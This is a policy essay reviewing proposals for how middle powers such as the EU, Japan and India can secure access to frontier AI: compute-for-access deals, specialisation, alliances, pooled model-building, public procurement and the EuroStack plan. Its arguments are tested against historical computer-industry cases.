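*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) argues that how much a country needs frontier models depends on how fast the best models improve and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. The most dangerous combination for middle powers is fast progress with a large premium, because the US would then have both a reason and the means to restrict its best models.

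Leicht thinks the premium will probably be large enough that middle powers should import frontier AI. He and Dean Ball argued earlier, in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), that these countries should compete on adopting it well. Under his main proposal, "compute for access", a government offers American companies cheap power and quick permits for data centres, and in return they guarantee its public bodies and businesses the use of their models. He prefers contracts with companies to treaties with Washington, since a company with billions invested abroad would lobby against a ban.

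He separates three risks that need different remedies. If suppliers raise prices, a country needs to be able to switch between them. If they ration computing during a shortage, it needs suppliers in several places and some capacity at home. He suggests preparing for a complete cut-off with secure domestic data centres for national security work, and a second-best developer in a friendly country as a reserve.

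Bargaining worked in the past when a country could withhold something the supplier badly wanted. Japan got IBM's patents, and Brazil eventually got Digital's designs. India, a tiny part of IBM's business, got nothing from it. A government that offers only land would be in India's position, because the company can build elsewhere. Spare electricity gives more leverage while data centres are short of it. Being a large customer may help less than it did for Japan because, as Leicht notes, serving each new user takes scarce computing power.

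Japan also asked for something its companies could keep using. An access guarantee leaves a country with nothing if a government overrides it, as Washington could have done in June regardless of the contracts. A country in a strong bargaining position would do better to ask also for engineering jobs and training, or for permanent rights to run an older model on its own chips.

Caffarra (2026), a competition economist who wants Europe to build its own technology, rejects the whole approach in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*. She asks who will control the combined system once European factories have fed their data into American models. She expects the American companies to take most of the profit, as they did in cloud computing.

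Indian software firms give her argument some support, because those that sold labour to foreign clients earned little per worker for decades. But they stayed Indian-owned and grew enormously while working closely with stronger foreign companies. Much depended on whether they could change clients. A factory that has built its production around one company's AI model may find it harder to switch suppliers.

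### Specialise, align, share or hedge

Chatham House describes four approaches that a country can combine. The first is to specialise in one part of the AI supply chain until other countries cannot do without what it supplies. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Winter-Levy and his co-authors find that such chokepoints are valuable in almost every future they consider.

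South Korea's memory chips and Taiwan's contract manufacturing are the best precedents for specialising. Both countries started with a narrow product that foreign companies already wanted, but took years to gain any leverage. Chatham House recommends concentrating on one or two fields, though it admits that nobody knows which companies will hold a position like ASML's in the 2030s. It also recommends blocking foreign takeovers of important firms, and cites as a warning Britain's decision to let Google buy the AI company DeepMind in 2014 for around $500 million.

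Vietnam is trying something similar to Taiwan's early strategy. According to the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge, it wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% in ten years. This is a sensible way to build an industry, but an 8% share would not give Vietnam a chokepoint, because customers could turn to the suppliers of the other 92%.

The second approach is to align with one superpower in return for access. The United Arab Emirates did this from a strong position because it had money and energy that American companies wanted. Alignment probably helped Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in the earlier period, when the US kept its market open to them. But the June 2026 order applied to all foreign nationals, including those from friendly countries, so even an aligned country can't be certain of keeping its access.

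Sharing, which means pooling money and bargaining power with other middle powers, has the weakest precedent of the four strategies. Unidata, the European computer alliance of the 1970s, lasted only two years. Chatham House says that sharing works best among states that trust each other and can enforce collective discipline, which Unidata's members could not do.

The last approach, hedging, combines suppliers from different blocs with domestic systems where independence matters most. Chatham House names Japan and Singapore as examples. India's CMC similarly combined Soviet processors with Western disk drives. Hedging needs engineers who can make such combinations work and governments that can tolerate suspicion from several sides. It is probably the most practical of the four approaches for a middle power with good engineers but little leverage.

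### Use public purchasing to preserve choice

Brookings wants middle powers to keep enough capacity of their own to choose between the US and China. Under what it calls "modular sovereignty", they would share whatever needs scale, such as large training runs, and keep control of how they use the results. They would concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and other places where buyers care who controls the system. A possible starting point is Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that is developing models for robots.

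The plan's most distinctive part is binding public orders. Public bodies in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Moving 1% of that to European, Japanese and South Korean suppliers would give them €20 billion in sales, twice the public money on offer for the EU's planned AI gigafactories.

In the old drives, captive public customers did little to improve ECIL in India or CII in France, whereas Japan's manufacturers had to win most of their customers themselves. Governments should therefore let several firms compete for public orders and keep those orders to a minority of each firm's sales. Brookings' proposal that Europe, Japan and South Korea open their tenders to one another would help create that competition.

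Brookings also compares two European joint ventures. Airbus had binding orders from customers and a company responsible for delivering the aircraft. Gaia-X, which was supposed to create a European cloud, had a standards association, little capital and no single product. This is a fair diagnosis of Gaia-X, but Japan's YS-11 airliner also had one responsible company and lost a large amount of money under cost-plus contracts, so contract terms matter as much as having a responsible company.

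Two weaknesses would remain. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it is exposed to American export rules. Brookings thinks a credible effort needs several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national sources can provide only tens of billions. Washington may also object. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling partner countries to avoid "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations, but could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

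### Pool resources to build a frontier model

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI website that does not represent the organisation's official view, makes the economic case for a joint model. Training a model costs the same however many countries use it, while the cost of running it grows with use, so it makes sense to share the training cost. Each country can then run its own copies under its own laws.

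The article is optimistic partly because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China. But that count includes people who grew up in Paris or Toronto and now work in California, and a joint project would have to persuade them to leave.

Chips are the bigger obstacle. According to a related memo, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the G7 countries other than the US have only about 7% as much AI compute as the US. The article cites Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 GPUs, and five planned European gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each. Together they would have about 524,000 chips, roughly a sixth of the 3 million in Leicht's estimate. The gigafactories are also running late. Brookings expects the first in about mid-2028, whereas the article predicted them by 2027.

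Leicht's coalition would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, because he doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would risk their ties with Washington. It would need American chips to stop depending on American models. To keep getting them, it would threaten to withhold ASML's machines and other supplies that Nvidia depends on. Leicht regards the coalition as the only real insurance against a hostile or erratic US, but thinks it probably won't form.

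He also thinks a half-sized version would be worthless, since it would produce one more follower. The Japanese chip project of 1976–80 gives some reason to disagree. Its five members shared research on common problems but kept competing on products. Middle powers could cooperate in the same way on tests, training data or more efficient training methods without committing $500 billion. They would probably gain less than Japan did, because Japan's companies were already close to the leaders.

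### Build a European stack

*EuroStack* (Bria, Timmers and Gernone, 2025) proposes the most ambitious programme. Europe imports over 80% of its digital technology, and the plan would spend €300 billion over ten years to develop European capabilities in every layer, from chips and networks to cloud services, software and AI. It explicitly describes complete self-sufficiency as neither feasible nor desirable, although it has a reputation as a bid for independence.

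The old drives offer more evidence against this strategy than against any other. Brazil's local content rules and India's limits on chip imports both held back the computer makers they were meant to help. A weak domestic layer raises costs for everyone who has to build on it, and the more layers a government protects, the more often this happens. The "Made-in-Europe" standards that Bria calls for could have the same effect if they forced companies to buy inferior components.

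The budget is also small for so many tasks. Europe would spend €30 billion (about $35 billion) a year, roughly 5% of what the five big American companies will invest in 2026. IBM's rivals in the 1960s were outspent too, but they concentrated their budgets on computers.

Some parts of the plan are better than the plan as a whole. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank that supported the report, suggests starting with €10 billion, about 3% of the total, for demonstration projects chosen in an open competition. Europe could then find out which layers it is good at before spending the rest, and drop the failures early if ministers were willing.

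### How much can a few famous cases prove?

All these tests rely on about nine countries or blocs, and historians did not pick them at random. They wrote about Brazil because its policy was extreme, and about Taiwan because TSMC became one of the world's most important companies. Suppose 20 governments had tried to specialise and four had succeeded. If historians studied all four successes but only four of the failures, specialising would seem to work half the time, when the true rate was one in five. Winter-Levy and his co-authors cite Taiwan's chips and China's electric vehicles as bets that succeeded, but a minister can't learn from such examples how often similar bets fail.

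The cases are particularly weak evidence about importing. Most countries bought foreign computers and never tried to build an industry, so they hardly appear in this history. Brazil's buyers lost hundreds of millions of dollars, but we don't know whether importing freely would have left the country with a stronger technology sector, a weaker one, or much the same one. Comparing Brazil with Mexico helps only a little, because the two countries differed in many other ways.

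How a project is judged also depends on when it is assessed. In 1990 TSMC was a small company with dated technology, and a cautious economist might have called it a doubtful use of public money. Most of today's AI projects are younger than TSMC was then.

Comparisons within one country are more reliable. The same Japanese ministry did well with computers and badly with an airliner, and the Indian government hindered hardware more than software. These comparisons show how particular rules changed people's behaviour, and there is no obvious reason why a cost-plus contract or a captive customer would work differently in AI. But we can't use them to estimate how likely a given country is to succeed.

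AI may also break the pattern. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, and Fujitsu still caught up with IBM. But AI companies now use their own models to do much of the work of building the next ones, and they can keep the best models to themselves. If that speeds up the leaders enough, followers could fall further behind each year even if their governments avoided every mistake that Brazil, India and France made.
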